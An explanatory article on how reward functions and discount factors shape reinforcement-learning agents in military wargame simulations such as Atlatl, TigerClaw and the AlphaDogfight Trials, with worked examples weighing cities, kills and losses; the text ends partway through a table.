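# How reward functions shape wargame agents: capturing territory, preserving units and eliminating the enemy

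## How a wargame agent learns from reward

A wargame models a conflict without using real forces. Players make decisions for the opposing sides, and each decision changes what happens next. Some wargames use a map and cardboard counters, while others run entirely on a computer and look much like video games. In hex-and-counter wargames, two players move units across a map of hexagonal cells. *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) lists features that set these games apart from classical board games, including complex effects of terrain on units, maps of many sizes, and turns that can involve decisions for hundreds of units.

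Militaries hold wargames to train officers, test plans and carry out research. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning Through Feudal Multi-agent Hierarchy* (2022), a thesis from the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, argues that artificial intelligence could make wargaming cheaper and faster and offer new insights. In *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, his doctoral dissertation at the same school, Black (2024) adds that planners mostly examine their own side's plan and give little thought to how an adversary with its own aims would respond. Officers with the same training may also share blind spots. A software opponent can provide some of the opposition that planners leave out, and it can play far more games than people can. Black ran many of his agents through 100,000 games each.

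Interest has grown since then. In October 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reported plans for US Marines and other service members to play against an AI-controlled adversary in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The following month, a senior Air Force official predicted that AI would transform military wargames, as Losey (2026) reported in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*.

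A staff may want to rehearse against an enemy that fights in a particular way, such as digging in around a town or readily sacrificing its units, rather than against the strongest available player. *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2023), from a project of Airbus and the German armed forces, describes an agent that takes its objective in words from a human operator. The operator can change the objective during play, for instance from moving unseen into an area to destroying all enemy forces once the two sides meet. Each objective has its own reward in training. Black wanted variety for a different purpose, and assembled a library of specialised agents from which a program could pick the one best suited to the current position.

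### Learning by trial and error

Most software opponents in wargames have followed scripts, which are rules a programmer wrote in advance. Scripts are predictable and easy to inspect, but they work poorly in situations the programmer did not foresee. Reinforcement learning replaces these rules with a policy that a program improves through trial and error.

At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment, here the simulation, returns a new state and a number called the reward. The agent's designer writes the reward function, the rule that produces this number. The agent learns a policy, which gives the probability of choosing each possible action in each state.

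Training does not aim at the largest immediate reward. It aims at the largest discounted return, the sum of all rewards from the present step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Black set γ to 0.93 in one group of experiments and to 0.99 in another. A reward twenty decisions away counts for about 23 per cent of its full value at 0.93 and about 82 per cent at 0.99. A side with four units makes roughly twenty decisions in a ten-phase game of the kind Black used, so γ largely determines how much the end of such a game affects the agent's opening moves.

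Black trained his agents with a deep Q-network. This neural network estimates Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays well afterwards. After an action, the program compares this estimate with a better-informed one, which is the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate for the new state. It then adjusts the network to narrow the gap. Over millions of steps, the estimates for early decisions come to reflect the later rewards they lead to. At the start of training the agent acts entirely at random, which lets it discover what its actions do. The share of random actions then falls steadily to 1 per cent.

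Assigning credit to particular actions is hard because a unit may fall late in the game as a result of a careless advance several turns earlier, and the reward does not identify the mistake. The agent must also cope with positions it has never met, and keep trying unfamiliar actions while using those that already work. It has no independent notion of a sound attack or a well-held town, so it has no reason to learn anything the reward function leaves out. Möbius and colleagues warn that units rewarded only for eliminating enemies may neglect to avoid casualties or to complete their mission.

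### Why the opponent matters

In a wargame, a policy's return depends on what the opponent does, whereas the value of a route through a maze doesn't depend on anyone else. Rock, paper, scissors is a simple example. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper then scores an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round, and always playing scissors averages −0.25. If the opponent favours scissors by the same margin instead, paper becomes the worst choice. Choosing among all three at random with equal probability averages zero against any opponent, but it can't exploit an opponent's bad habits.

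A learning algorithm treats the opponent as part of the environment. When the opponent follows a fixed rule, the consequences of each action stay stable and the agent can settle on a good reply. A policy that worked earlier in training may stop working if the opponent is also learning, as in self-play, where an agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself. Black trained and tested his agents against one scripted opponent. His scores therefore measure how well an agent plays against that script, and are much weaker evidence of how it would fare against a person.

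### The Atlatl simulation

Black's experiments used Atlatl, a combat simulation from the Naval Postgraduate School. Black and Darken (2024) call its combat model "purposefully simplistic" in *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning*. Atlatl gives up realism so that researchers can train and compare agents quickly.

Two sides, blue and red, fight on a board of hexagonal cells, some of which are cities. In one of Black's main experiments, the board was five cells by five and had one city, and each side had two to four infantry units. A generator placed the two forces at random on opposite sides of the board. The city went in the smaller force's half, or on the line between the halves if the forces were equal.

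The two sides alternate phases, and two phases make a turn. In each phase, one side's units may each act once. An infantry unit can either pass or choose one of the six neighbouring cells, which gives it seven choices. Choosing an empty cell moves the unit there, and choosing a cell with an enemy in it starts an attack. The agent decides for one unit at a time. In the basic version, it receives the game state as 18 grids laid over the board, which record information such as the position and strength of every unit, the terrain, the owner of each city, the current phase and the score so far.

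Every unit starts with 100 points of strength, and each point of damage to it earns the other side one point. When a unit's strength drops below 50, Atlatl removes it from the board and awards the other side its remaining strength as points, so destroying a unit always earns 100 points in total. For example, a unit that has fallen to 60 has already given the other side 40 points. If a further hit of 15 brings it to 45, the other side gets 15 points for the damage and 45 for the remaining strength.

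A city belongs to neither side until a unit enters it. That unit's side then owns the city, even after the unit leaves, until an enemy unit enters.

The scripted opponent, Pass-Agg, is named for its two postures, passive and aggressive. At each decision it totals each side's remaining strength. It adopts the aggressive posture if its own total is equal or greater, and the passive one otherwise. In either posture, a unit with an enemy next to it attacks, choosing at random if there are several. When moving, an aggressive unit goes to the reachable cell with the smallest sum of two distances, one to the nearest enemy and one to the nearest city. A passive unit goes to the reachable cell closest to a city.

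Black found Pass-Agg effective for such a simple player, and it regularly earns reasonable scores. However, its rules have gaps that a learning agent could exploit. Pass-Agg never retreats from a losing fight and doesn't account for how many phases remain.

### Game score and training reward

Atlatl judges a finished game from the blue side's point of view:

score = (blue city points + blue combat points) − (red city points + red combat points)

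Combat points are for damage and removals. City points are for controlling cities, and each phase 24 of them are divided equally among all the cities on the board. A single city is therefore worth 24 points a phase to its owner, while two cities are worth 12 each (Black and Darken, 2025, *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*).

In a ten-phase game with one city and four units a side, blue can earn at most 10 × 24 = 240 points from the city and 4 × 100 = 400 from combat, or 640 in all. To score 640, it must own the city from the first phase, destroy every red unit and lose no strength itself. Black reports a highest score of exactly 640 and a lowest of −640 in games with these settings. These scores confirm this reading of the rules and show that a city earns its owner points in every phase, including the enemy's.

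The score is a margin of points, so an agent trained to maximise its average score will prefer a gamble on a crushing victory to a safe, narrow win whenever the gamble has the higher average. The scoring formula reflects a human judgement about what matters in war, including the choice of 24 points as the value of a town, and Atlatl lets users change it.

The training reward is separate from the score, and the designer decides how closely it resembles the score. The most direct choice is to reward the agent after each step with the change in the score. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score, so an agent that maximised their sum would also maximise the final score. When the discount factor γ is below 1, points won early count for more than points won late, so even this reward gives the agent a slightly different goal from maximising the final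 score.

Designers often deliberately replace the raw game score with an engineered reward, which they build from the score or from other events in the game. One of Black's engineered rewards starts from the change in score and adjusts it so that the agent takes more care of its own units. Another ignores the score and rewards the agent for keeping units together near cities and massing attacks on a single enemy. These rewards run on different scales, so 50 points of one can't be compared with 50 points of another. A rising reward curve during training shows that an agent is getting better at what its own reward function measures. Black compared agents by game score, which is the same for all of them, though an agent can score poorly and still behave as its designer intended.

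### Three levels of agent

On a small board, one agent can choose every move. This approach fails on larger boards because the number of possible positions grows exponentially. In one of Black's tests, the best directly trained agent outscored the scripted baseline on boards up to five by five cells but scored lower than it at six by six. Black responded by dividing the decisions among three levels of agent, arranged like a chain of command.

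The lowest level is the Operator, which controls a single unit and picks one of the seven actions described above. The Manager, one level up, has no piece on the board. It assigns an area of 5×5 cells to a group of up to three Operators, which move there and fight within it. A Commander assigns its Managers an area of 10×10 cells, a quarter of a 20×20 board. Managers and Commanders both choose an area by laying a 3×3 grid over the space they can see and selecting one of its nine squares, so their number of options stays the same as the board grows.

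The levels also act at different intervals. An Operator acts in each of its own side's phases, whereas an order from a higher level stays in force until some condition ends it. In Black and Darken's version, a learning Manager directs scripted units and chooses a new area only after all its surviving units have reached the previous one. On the way to an area, units attack any enemy that comes within reach. Once inside, they follow the script, using only information about that area.

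Each level has its own engineered reward, and Black trained the levels one at a time, from the bottom up, because a Manager cannot learn which orders work while its units' behaviour keeps changing. Separate rewards mean more work for the designer, since a reward that makes an Operator aggressive may not do the same for a Commander. The Operator chooses which neighbouring cell to strike, while the Commander chooses which quarter of the map to enter.

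## Weighing territory against losses and kills

Territory, enemy losses and friendly losses have no natural common measure, but a reward function has to combine them in a single sum. The relative sizes of the terms therefore determine how many units an agent should be ready to lose for a city, and how many kills it should pass up to keep one. A designer may never calculate these exchange rates, which also shift with other factors, such as the length of the game.

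### Cities earn by the phase, kills only once

Atlatl awards 24 points a phase for holding a lone city and 100 for destroying a unit, so a city held for more than four phases is worth more than a kill. Under these same rules, holding the city for 10 phases earns 240 points, equal to 2.4 destroyed units. Holding it for 40 phases earns 960 points, and 80 phases would earn 1,920, about as much as 19 destroyed units.

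The rate also depends on who would otherwise own the city. Taking it from the enemy changes the margin by 48 points a phase, because the attacker gains 24 and the enemy stops earning 24. Sacrificing a unit to seize an enemy city is therefore worthwhile if the attacker holds the city for three phases.

In Black's ten-phase games, the whole enemy force was worth 200 to 400 points and the city 240. On 10×10 boards, he allowed 40 phases and gave each side six or nine units, which made the cities worth 960 points and the enemy force 600 or 900. With nine units, a side could hold every city throughout, lose its whole force at the end without destroying a single enemy unit, and still win by 60 points.

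Black and Darken tied the length of the game to the size of the board. A board n cells long had 4n phases, so its city was worth 96n points. Each side had at most n units, which were worth 100n points in total. With the largest forces, the balance between territory and combat was therefore almost the same on every board. A designer who wants a longer game without making territory worth more can also award fewer points per phase. In a 40-phase game, 6 points a phase would bring the city's value back to the 240 points it had in the ten-phase game.

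### How discounting changes the rate

These totals leave out discounting. In Black's unit-level experiments the discount factor γ applies at each agent step, and a step is one unit's decision. A side with four surviving units takes four steps in its own phase and none in the enemy's, so four steps cover a turn of two phases. A city earns 48 points in that time. If those points reach the agent together, after its last unit has acted, the value of holding the city from the start is

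V = 48 × (γ³ + γ⁷ + γ¹¹ + …)

with one term for each turn. The table gives the result for Black's two discount factors.

| Phases held | No discounting | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 240 | 215 | 117 |
| 40 | 960 | 653 | 153 |
| 80 | 1,920 | 945 | 153 |

A unit destroyed on the next step is still worth 100 points. With a discount factor of 0.93, a city held for 80 phases is therefore worth about one and a half immediate kills instead of 19, and extending the game from 40 to 80 phases adds less than one point.

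The number of units also matters, because a larger force takes more steps in each turn. With a discount factor of 0.93, a city held indefinitely is worth about 330 points to a side with two units but only 56 to a side with nine, so the larger force should prefer one immediate kill to holding the city permanently. Black used 0.93 in the experiment with forces of up to twelve units, where this effect is strong, and 0.99 in the ten-phase games with two to four units, where it is slight.

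Some experimental evidence suggests that the discount factor affects tactics. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work by Boron and Darken on small tactical engagements. A designer could lead the trained units to follow different principles of war, such as mass (the concentration of force), by changing the discount factor.

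Black kept the discount factor γ at 0.93 for Managers, although they make far fewer decisions than single units do. A Manager that gives an order every four phases takes ten steps in a 40-phase game. If γ is applied once per decision, a reward at the last step keeps 52 per cent of its weight. A unit-level agent with six surviving units takes 120 steps in the same game, and a reward at the last step keeps about 0.02 per cent. Rewards at the end of the game can therefore still influence a Manager's first decisions, but they have almost no effect on the unit-level agent's.

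### An engineered reward with a cut-off at zero

The engineered reward that adjusts the change in score to protect the agent's own units has this form in Black and Darken's paper:

R_engineered = max(R_raw, 0) × S_c / S_o + B_t I_t

R_raw is the change in the game score since the previous step. S_c is the current total strength of the agent's side, and S_o is its starting total. B_t is a terminal bonus of 25 points, and I_t is 1 when the game ends and 0 otherwise. Black's dissertation has the same equation under the name Boron. An agent that gains 40 points with 300 of its original 400 strength left receives 40 × 0.75 = 30.

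The first term replaces every fall in the score with zero. An attack with equal chances of raising or lowering the score by 40 points leaves the score unchanged on average, but its average reward, before scaling by strength, is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 0 = 20. The attack therefore has a higher average immediate reward than a move that is certain to gain 15 points. If the failed attack lowered the score by 100 instead, the average change in score would be −30, but the average reward would still be 20.

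The cut-off also affects the value of retaking a city. An enemy-held city lowers the agent's score by 24 points a phase, but if nothing else happens in the step, the reward is zero, the same as if nobody owned the city. The agent therefore gets the same reward for capturing an empty city as for capturing an enemy one, although the second capture is worth twice as much in the game score. The rewards differ only when gains and losses fall in the same step. If the agent does 40 points of damage while the enemy gains 24 from its city, R_raw is 16, whereas it would be 40 if the city were empty.

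For the same reason, two equally successful attacks may bring different rewards depending on the order in which the units moved. Each step runs from one unit's decision to the next, so the step that begins with the last unit's action should also include the enemy's whole phase. Damage the enemy does in that phase can cancel the last unit's reward, but not the rewards of units that acted earlier.

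Unless the agent's own losses offset a gain in the same step, they matter only through the multiplier S_c / S_o, which reduces every later gain. Suppose a side began with four units and expects to gain another 240 points. Losing one unit removes a quarter of its original strength and so reduces those gains by 60 points, whereas the game score deducts 100. The reduction would be 120 points for a side that began with two units and about 27 for one that began with nine. In general, losing a unit reduces the agent's expected future gains by their total divided by its original number of units, so the reduction falls towards zero as the game nears its end.

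This reduction in future gains can be smaller than the reward for a kill, which makes some trades attractive even though they leave the score unchanged. With four units at full strength and 240 points still to come, losing one unit to destroy another gains 100 points at once and forfeits 60 later, provided the two events fall in separate steps. If 800 points lay ahead, the loss would forfeit 200 and the agent should refuse the trade. The same formula can therefore favour aggression in a short game and caution in a long one. Discounting encourages aggression because it shrinks the future gains that a loss would put at risk. The agent also has to learn separately how much it loses when a unit can no longer fight or capture anything.

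Black adapted the reward for Managers by adding up all the changes in score while an order was in force and applying the cut-off to the total. If a Manager's units gain 100 points and lose 60 under one order, the Manager receives 40 before scaling. A unit-level agent that met those two changes in separate steps would receive 100 and then zero. Although the two formulas look nearly the same, only the Manager has a direct reason to avoid losses. Black also subtracted 25 points when a Manager chose the same area as another.

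All of this follows from the equation. Black and Darken's experiment can't show how strongly the reward affected play, because both of their learning agents had the same one. On 5×5 boards, the agent whose view of the board was centred on the unit about to move averaged 225 points, while the agent with a fixed view of the whole board averaged −489. The exchange rate describes what a fully trained agent should prefer, but an agent may never become fully trained.

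### The river crossing in TigerClaw

The TigerClaw scenario rewards an agent once for gaining ground instead of continuously for holding it. US Army experts wrote the scenario, in which an armoured Blue force must cross a dry riverbed with only two usable crossing points and defeat the Red force on the other side. Researchers at the Army Research Laboratory recreated it in the commercial strategy game StarCraft II. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2023) lists the rewards as +10 for each Blue unit that crosses and −10 for retreating. The agent also gets +10 for each Red unit it destroys and −10 for each Blue unit it loses.

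A crossing, a kill and a loss therefore have the same weight. A unit that crosses and then falls nets zero points, and one that also destroys a single enemy before falling nets 10. Two years earlier, Goecks and colleagues listed +10 for "the Blue Force crossing" without saying whether each unit earns it. If the whole force earned it only once, crossing the river would be worth no more than a single kill, and the agent would have much less reason to cross under fire. In either version, the value of the crossing doesn't depend on how long the battle lasts, whereas the value of a city in Atlatl does.

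Goecks and colleagues found that their trained agent earned slightly more reward and lost fewer units than a human player, though the human played only 10 battles. *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration* (Waytowich, Hare and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment with the same reward, which shows how much losses can vary. Some agents trained from the start of the battle, as usual. Others trained on a curriculum that began near the end of a battle a human had played and moved the starting point back as the agent improved. Some agents received an image of the battlefield and others only a list of numbers. The last column below multiplies the average casualties by 10 points per unit.

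| Player | Blue losses | Red losses | Reward from combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.80 | 17.00 | 142.0 |
| Curriculum, with image | 2.94 | 13.17 | 102.3 |
| Curriculum, numbers only | 10.66 | 13.08 | 24.2 |
| Ordinary training, with image | 13.57 | 15.02 | 14.5 |
| Ordinary training, numbers only | 11.22 | 12.33 | 11.1 |

Of the two agents that saw the image, the one with ordinary training made more kills but took more than four times the losses. The more careful agent scored far higher under the reward, and a commander would probably rank the two the same way. The ordinary agent hadn't learned the better policy after more than 70 million steps of training. A designer who looked only at its losses might have raised the penalty for them, even though the problem was in the training.

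### Removing the payment for ground

Dabholkar and colleagues also trained agents on a map of the National Training Center (NTC) at Fort Irwin, California. Blue starts by defending Fort Irwin, and a script sends Red to seek out and destroy Blue. They kept the ±10 for units destroyed and lost but dropped the terrain term to encourage Blue to defend and focus on inflicting losses. In undisturbed play, however, the agent's strategy was "to aggressively pursue and eliminate the RedForce units".

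The reward values may explain the agent's strategy. Without the terrain term, Blue earns nothing for advancing or staying where it is, while a kill earns 10 points anywhere on the map. Holding a defensive line would earn more reward only if it gave Blue a better balance of kills and losses than advancing to meet the enemy. Dabholkar and colleagues observed the agent's strategy in replays but report no measure of how far it advanced. The NTC and TigerClaw maps also differ in terrain and in Red's script, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the missing terrain term.

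### Charging for distance and paying for approach

Goecks and colleagues also built TigerClaw in OpSim, a military planning simulator. The agent received +1 for destroying an enemy unit and +0.5 for damaging one, and lost the same amounts when its own units were destroyed or damaged. The reward accounted for territory through a distance penalty, which deducted 0.01 at every step for each kilometre between the agent and its goal. At 5 kilometres the penalty is 0.05 a step, so waiting there for 20 steps reduces the reward by as much as losing a unit. As in Atlatl, the weight of territory in the total reward grows with time.

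In 100 test battles, the trained commander lost an average of 0.4 units and destroyed 8.4 enemy units, while a commander following expert rules lost about 4 and destroyed 5.4. The trained commander did this by fighting only with its most lethal units, which had Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, and keeping vulnerable ones away from the enemy. The rule-based commander didn't learn from any reward, so the comparison can't show which reward weight made the trained commander cautious. Goecks and colleagues warn that trained agents will sacrifice units whenever this leads to a higher final reward, and that a penalty for losses is hard to balance against other goals.

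Small rewards at every step are especially hard to judge from their weights alone. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) lists the weights for a prototype US Army planning tool, in which a squad of about ten soldiers has to destroy an enemy squad of similar size. Eliminating the enemy squad earns 5 points, and losing the friendly squad subtracts 5. Each enemy soldier killed earns 0.45, and each friendly soldier killed subtracts 0.50. The squad also earns 0.002 for every decision that brings it closer to the enemy, in an episode of up to 5,000 steps. Destroying a squad of ten without loss is therefore worth 9.5 points, while 5,000 decisions that each brought the squad closer would be worth 10.

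With the full reward, the squad averaged 7.75 points over the second half of training and neither killed nor lost anyone. A version of the agent that received no extra reward for exploring unfamiliar situations averaged 8.20, also with no kills or losses. Its score can only have come from the rewards for approaching the enemy.

Discounting greatly reduces the total value of those rewards. Corbett set γ to 0.99, at which an endless stream of them is worth only 0.002 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.2. But a clean victory 1,000 decisions away is worth about 0.0004, so for much of a long march the agent had more to gain from the next few steps than from the battle ahead. When it reached the enemy, it still had little reason to accept an even fight, because equal chances of gaining 9.5 and losing 10 average −0.25.

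Corbett attributes the failure to the agent settling too early on a locally good route. The only version to record kills kept the rewards for ending an episode but set the squad's kill and loss rewards to zero. It averaged one kill and half a loss per episode. This is consistent with the idea that the penalty for casualties discouraged fighting, but Corbett reports only one set of averages for each version, so the difference could be due to chance.

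## Writing a reward for capture, preservation or elimination

To give an agent a particular style of play, a designer can start with the result that style should produce, such as a town under friendly control, an intact force or a destroyed enemy. These results often require different moves from the same position, so an agent that learns to achieve one may do poorly at the others.

### One position under three rewards

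In the following invented position, which uses Atlatl's scoring rules, blue has three units and red has two, all at full strength. Nobody has entered the only city, and five phases remain. Blue can choose from three plans:

- **Option A, hold:** Blue enters the city at once and owns it for all five phases. It does 20 points of damage and takes 40.
- **Option B, withdraw:** Blue moves out of reach and takes no damage. Red owns the city for all five phases.
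- **Option C, attack:** Blue destroys both red units and loses two of its own. Nobody enters the city.

| | A: hold | B: withdraw | C: attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| City points, blue minus red | 120 | −120 | 0 |
| Damage dealt | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| Damage taken | 40 | 0 | 200 |
| Game score | 100 | −120 | 0 |
| Blue strength left | 87% | 100% | 33% |

Holding the city has the highest game score and is also the best plan under a reward for territory. Withdrawing is the best plan under a reward for surviving strength, although it has the lowest game score of the three plans. Attacking is the best plan under a reward for damage dealt.

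A designer who rewards only territory must still decide whether to subtract red's points from blue's. If the reward counts only the points blue earns from the city, withdrawing and attacking both earn zero, and the agent has no reason to keep red out of a city blue can't hold. If the reward also subtracts red's points, withdrawing scores 120 points worse than attacking.

Designers often want to emphasise one result without ignoring the rest. One way is to give each part of the game score its own weight:

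reward = c × city points + d × damage dealt − l × damage taken

With all three weights at 1, this is the game score. Raising d, the weight on damage dealt, above about 1.56 makes attacking better than holding. Withdrawing becomes the best plan only when l, the penalty for losses, exceeds 6.5. Doubling d therefore changes the best plan, but doubling l does not. These thresholds apply only to this position, but a designer can calculate them for any position with known outcomes before training an agent.

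If the reward is blue's city points multiplied by the fraction of its strength that survives, holding earns 120 × 0.87 = 104 and the other two plans earn nothing. An agent can't make up for a lost city by keeping its units safe, as it could if the two measures were added. Multiplication therefore suits a designer who wants an opponent to hold a town and avoid needless losses while doing so.

### The Boron reward for Managers

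Black trained Managers, which choose an area for up to three units at a time, on seven different rewards. He gives an equation for only one of them, Boron:

R_engineered = max(R_m − P_g, 0) × S_m,c / S_m,o + B_t I_t

The equation applies the unit-level Boron reward to one Manager's units over a whole order. R_m is the number of points the units gained or lost, and P_g is the 25-point penalty for choosing the same area as another Manager. S_m,c / S_m,o is the share of the units' original strength that they still have, and the last term is again the 25-point terminal bonus.

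Suppose one Manager directs the three blue units in the example, and a single order covers the rest of the game. Under Boron, holding the city is worth 100 × 0.87 + 25 = 112 points, while withdrawing and attacking are each worth only the 25 points for reaching the end. Holding the city is therefore the best plan under Boron, as it is under the game score. But withdrawing and attacking earn the same reward, although their game scores differ by 120 points, so Boron gives an agent that can't hold the city no basis for choosing between them.

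The penalty for sharing an area is subtracted before the reward is cut off at zero, so it matters only when the Manager's units have gained points. Black intended the penalty to discourage sharing unless the advantage was overwhelming. However, the penalty is 25 points, a quarter of the value of a kill, so a Manager should share an area whenever doing so is likely to bring it one more kill.

The strength ratio covers only the Manager's own units, so another group's losses don't reduce its reward. Black and Darken print the equation with the current strength in both the numerator and the denominator. The fraction would then always equal 1, and the reward would no longer shrink as the Manager lost units. This is almost certainly a misprint, because their list of symbols includes the original strength.

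### The other six Manager rewards

Black describes the other six rewards in words, without equations or weights. The table summarises his descriptions, and its last column gives the plan each reward would favour in the example, ignoring any end-of-game bonuses.

| Reward | What earns reward | What counts for little or nothing | Best plan in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeat-and-Capture | Damage and cities, both above their game value | Losses, apart from a slight scaling by surviving strength | Hold or attack, depending on the weights |
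| Occupy-City | Control of cities, above its game value | Combat away from cities | Hold |
| Seize-Red-City | Taking cities from red and keeping them | Cities that red has never owned | None of the three |
| Defensive | Surviving strength | Cities and damage to the enemy | Withdraw |
| Kill | Damage and the defeat of the enemy, above their game value | Cities | Attack |
| Kamikaze | Damage and the defeat of the enemy, whatever the odds | Cities and the agent's own losses | Attack |

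Defeat-and-Capture encourages an agent to destroy every enemy and control every city. Raising the value of both damage and cities has the same effect as lowering the value of the agent's own units. If the reward in the example multiplied both by the same factor and still deducted losses at their game value, holding would remain the best plan up to a factor of about 2.7, and attacking would be best above that. Black doesn't say how far above their game value he set damage and cities, so his description doesn't show which plan his agent should have preferred.

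Occupy-City encourages a Manager to reach the cities early. Because ownership continues after a unit leaves, the Manager can capture one city and move on to the next, returning only if red threatens to retake the first. The reward also includes the performance of the whole side, which encourages Managers to help each other. But a Manager's reward then depends partly on events it had no part in, which makes it harder for the agent to learn which of its own orders worked. Black's training games had up to nine Managers and between zero and two cities. If each number of cities was equally likely, a third of the games had no city, and an agent could learn nothing about capturing one from them.

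Seize-Red-City suits a force whose task is to counter-attack. It works only after red has entered a city, and in the example nobody has entered one yet. An agent that enters the city first gets no reward for taking it from red, so it may do better by letting red in and then driving it out, even though entering at once would be better for the game score.

The Defensive reward is given to a Manager for keeping its units strong and alive, so its name is misleading to anyone who thinks of defence as holding ground. The surest way for a Manager to preserve its units may be to abandon the town. A staff that wants to rehearse against an enemy dug in around a town therefore needs a reward that includes city points, such as the product of city points and surviving strength.

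Kill and Kamikaze favour the same plan in the example, and Black doesn't make clear how much they differ. He says Kamikaze ignores the agent's own losses, but doesn't say whether Kill deducts them. This matters when blue is outnumbered. Suppose a lone blue unit can do 30 points of damage to a larger red force before being destroyed. Kamikaze gives it 30 points for attacking and nothing for staying away. If Kill deducts the lost unit at its game value of 100, attacking is worthwhile only if Kill also more than triples the value of damage.

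Kill also has a bonus for eliminating the whole enemy force, which Black scales by the force ratio at the start of the game. He doesn't say which side's strength goes on top of the fraction. For three blue units against two red ones, a bonus of 100 points would become 150 if blue's strength were on top and 67 if red's were. Putting blue on top makes easy victories worth more than victories against the odds, and putting red on top does the opposite.

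An agent trained on Kamikaze should still take some care of its units, because a surviving unit can do more damage later. A designer who leaves losses out of a reward therefore shouldn't expect an agent to sacrifice its units at the first opportunity. But the agent has no reason to keep a unit alive once no enemies remain or the game is too near its end for another attack.

Black seems to say that all six rewards also include end-of-game bonuses for destroying the entire enemy force and owning every city. If so, even the Defensive reward gives a Manager some incentive to finish off a beaten enemy, and Kill gives it some incentive to capture cities. However, his descriptions of the individual rewards list other bonuses for some of them, and it is impossible to tell without the equations how all the bonuses fit together.

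### What a Manager's orders can change

A reward can only influence which of its available actions an agent chooses. In training, the Managers' units followed a script that made them attack any enemy next to them, whichever reward the Manager was learning from. A Manager trained on Defensive therefore couldn't pull its units out of a fight and could only learn to send them where they were less likely to meet an enemy. Kamikaze couldn't make the units fight more recklessly either, because they already attacked at every opportunity. It could only change how often the Manager sent them towards the enemy.

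Black also wrote scripted Managers with similar aims, specifying their choices directly instead of through a reward. The scripted Killer always chooses the area containing the nearest enemy, and the scripted Hold keeps its units where they are. A script guarantees which move the Manager makes, but not that the move will achieve its aim. The scripted Killer heads for the nearest enemy even if a weaker one is only slightly farther away, whereas an agent trained on the Kill reward could learn to attack the weaker enemy first. But a script needs no training, and a reader can predict its next order.

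Commanders have even less opportunity to express a style because they give an order only once every 40 phases, or twice in an 80-phase game. Black trained them on the Boron, City and Kill rewards. The Boron version adds up the points of every unit under the Commander. He compares City with a Manager reward called Capture-City and Kill with one called Aggressive, but neither name appears in his list of seven. Capture-City is presumably Occupy-City, and Aggressive could be either Kill or Kamikaze.

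### Rewards for single units

At the level of single units, Black trained agents on Boron and three other rewards. The agents trained on these three all averaged negative game scores in their first test, which he expected because he had trained them for particular behaviours rather than for points. He again describes the rewards without equations:

- **Scotty**, which ignores the game score, rewards units for staying together near cities and for massing on one enemy when they outnumber the other side.
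- **Killer**, a modified version of Scotty, rewards only damage to the enemy, even when the attack is unsound.
- **City**, also based on Scotty, rewards units for occupying cities and staying grouped around them. Units should attack only when an enemy comes within range.

In the example, Killer favours attacking and City favours holding. Because blue outnumbers red three to two, Scotty would encourage all three blue units to stay near the city and attack the same red unit, which matches neither plan exactly.

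Scotty and City reward methods as well as results. Occupying a city is a result, but staying close together is useful only if it helps the units win or survive. Rewarding a method gives the agent feedback long before the outcome of the battle is clear and gives the designer more control over how the agent fights. But it also builds the designer's tactical beliefs into the agent. On a board with two cities on opposite sides, a force that has learned to stay together may leave one to the enemy.

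The City reward also differs from the game score in what counts as holding a city. Under Atlatl's scoring rules, a single unit could capture the city and then leave to fight elsewhere while its side continued to score. The City reward encourages the force to stay around the city. A designer may want this from a garrison, but it wastes units when no enemy is near.

### Aggressive and conservative fighter pilots

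Separate rewards for separate styles have also produced distinct behaviour in a very different combat simulation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that Lockheed Martin entered in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition of one-on-one dogfights between simulated F-16 fighters run by the US defence research agency DARPA. An aircraft does damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet, and does more damage per second at shorter distances. The fight ends when either aircraft runs out of health or after 300 seconds.

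The agent had three flying policies, each with its own reward. Two of them, the aggressive shooter and the conservative shooter, used the same four terms:

r = r_θ + r_gunsnap(blue) + r_gunsnap(red) + r_deck

The term r_θ penalises the agent for pointing its nose away from the opponent. It equals −θ^(4/9), where θ is the angle between the nose and the opponent, as a fraction of 180 degrees. The blue gun-snap term rewards the agent for having the opponent in its sights, and the red one penalises it for being in the opponent's sights. The deck term penalises flying too low.

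The two shooters differ only in how the gun-snap terms vary with the distance d, in feet. For the conservative shooter, the multiplier is 3 for aiming at the opponent and −3 for the reverse, at every distance. The aggressive shooter has these multipliers:

- for aiming at the opponent, 2 × ((2900 − d) / 1900 + 1) between 1,000 and 2,900 feet, and 2 at other distances
- for being in the opponent's sights, −2 × ((4100 − d) / 3700 + 1) between 400 and 4,100 feet, and −2 at other distances

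Other factors reduce the terms smoothly to zero outside the useful range. The next table shows these factors combined with the multipliers at three distances, when the attacker's nose points directly at its target.

| Distance | Damage per second | Aggressive: reward for aiming | Aggressive: penalty in enemy's sights | Conservative: reward for aiming | Conservative: penalty in enemy's sights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
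| 1,200 feet | 0.72 | 3.72 | 3.57 | 2.95 | 3.00 |
| 1,950 feet | 0.42 | 3.00 | 3.16 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2,500 feet | 0.20 | 2.42 | 2.86 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

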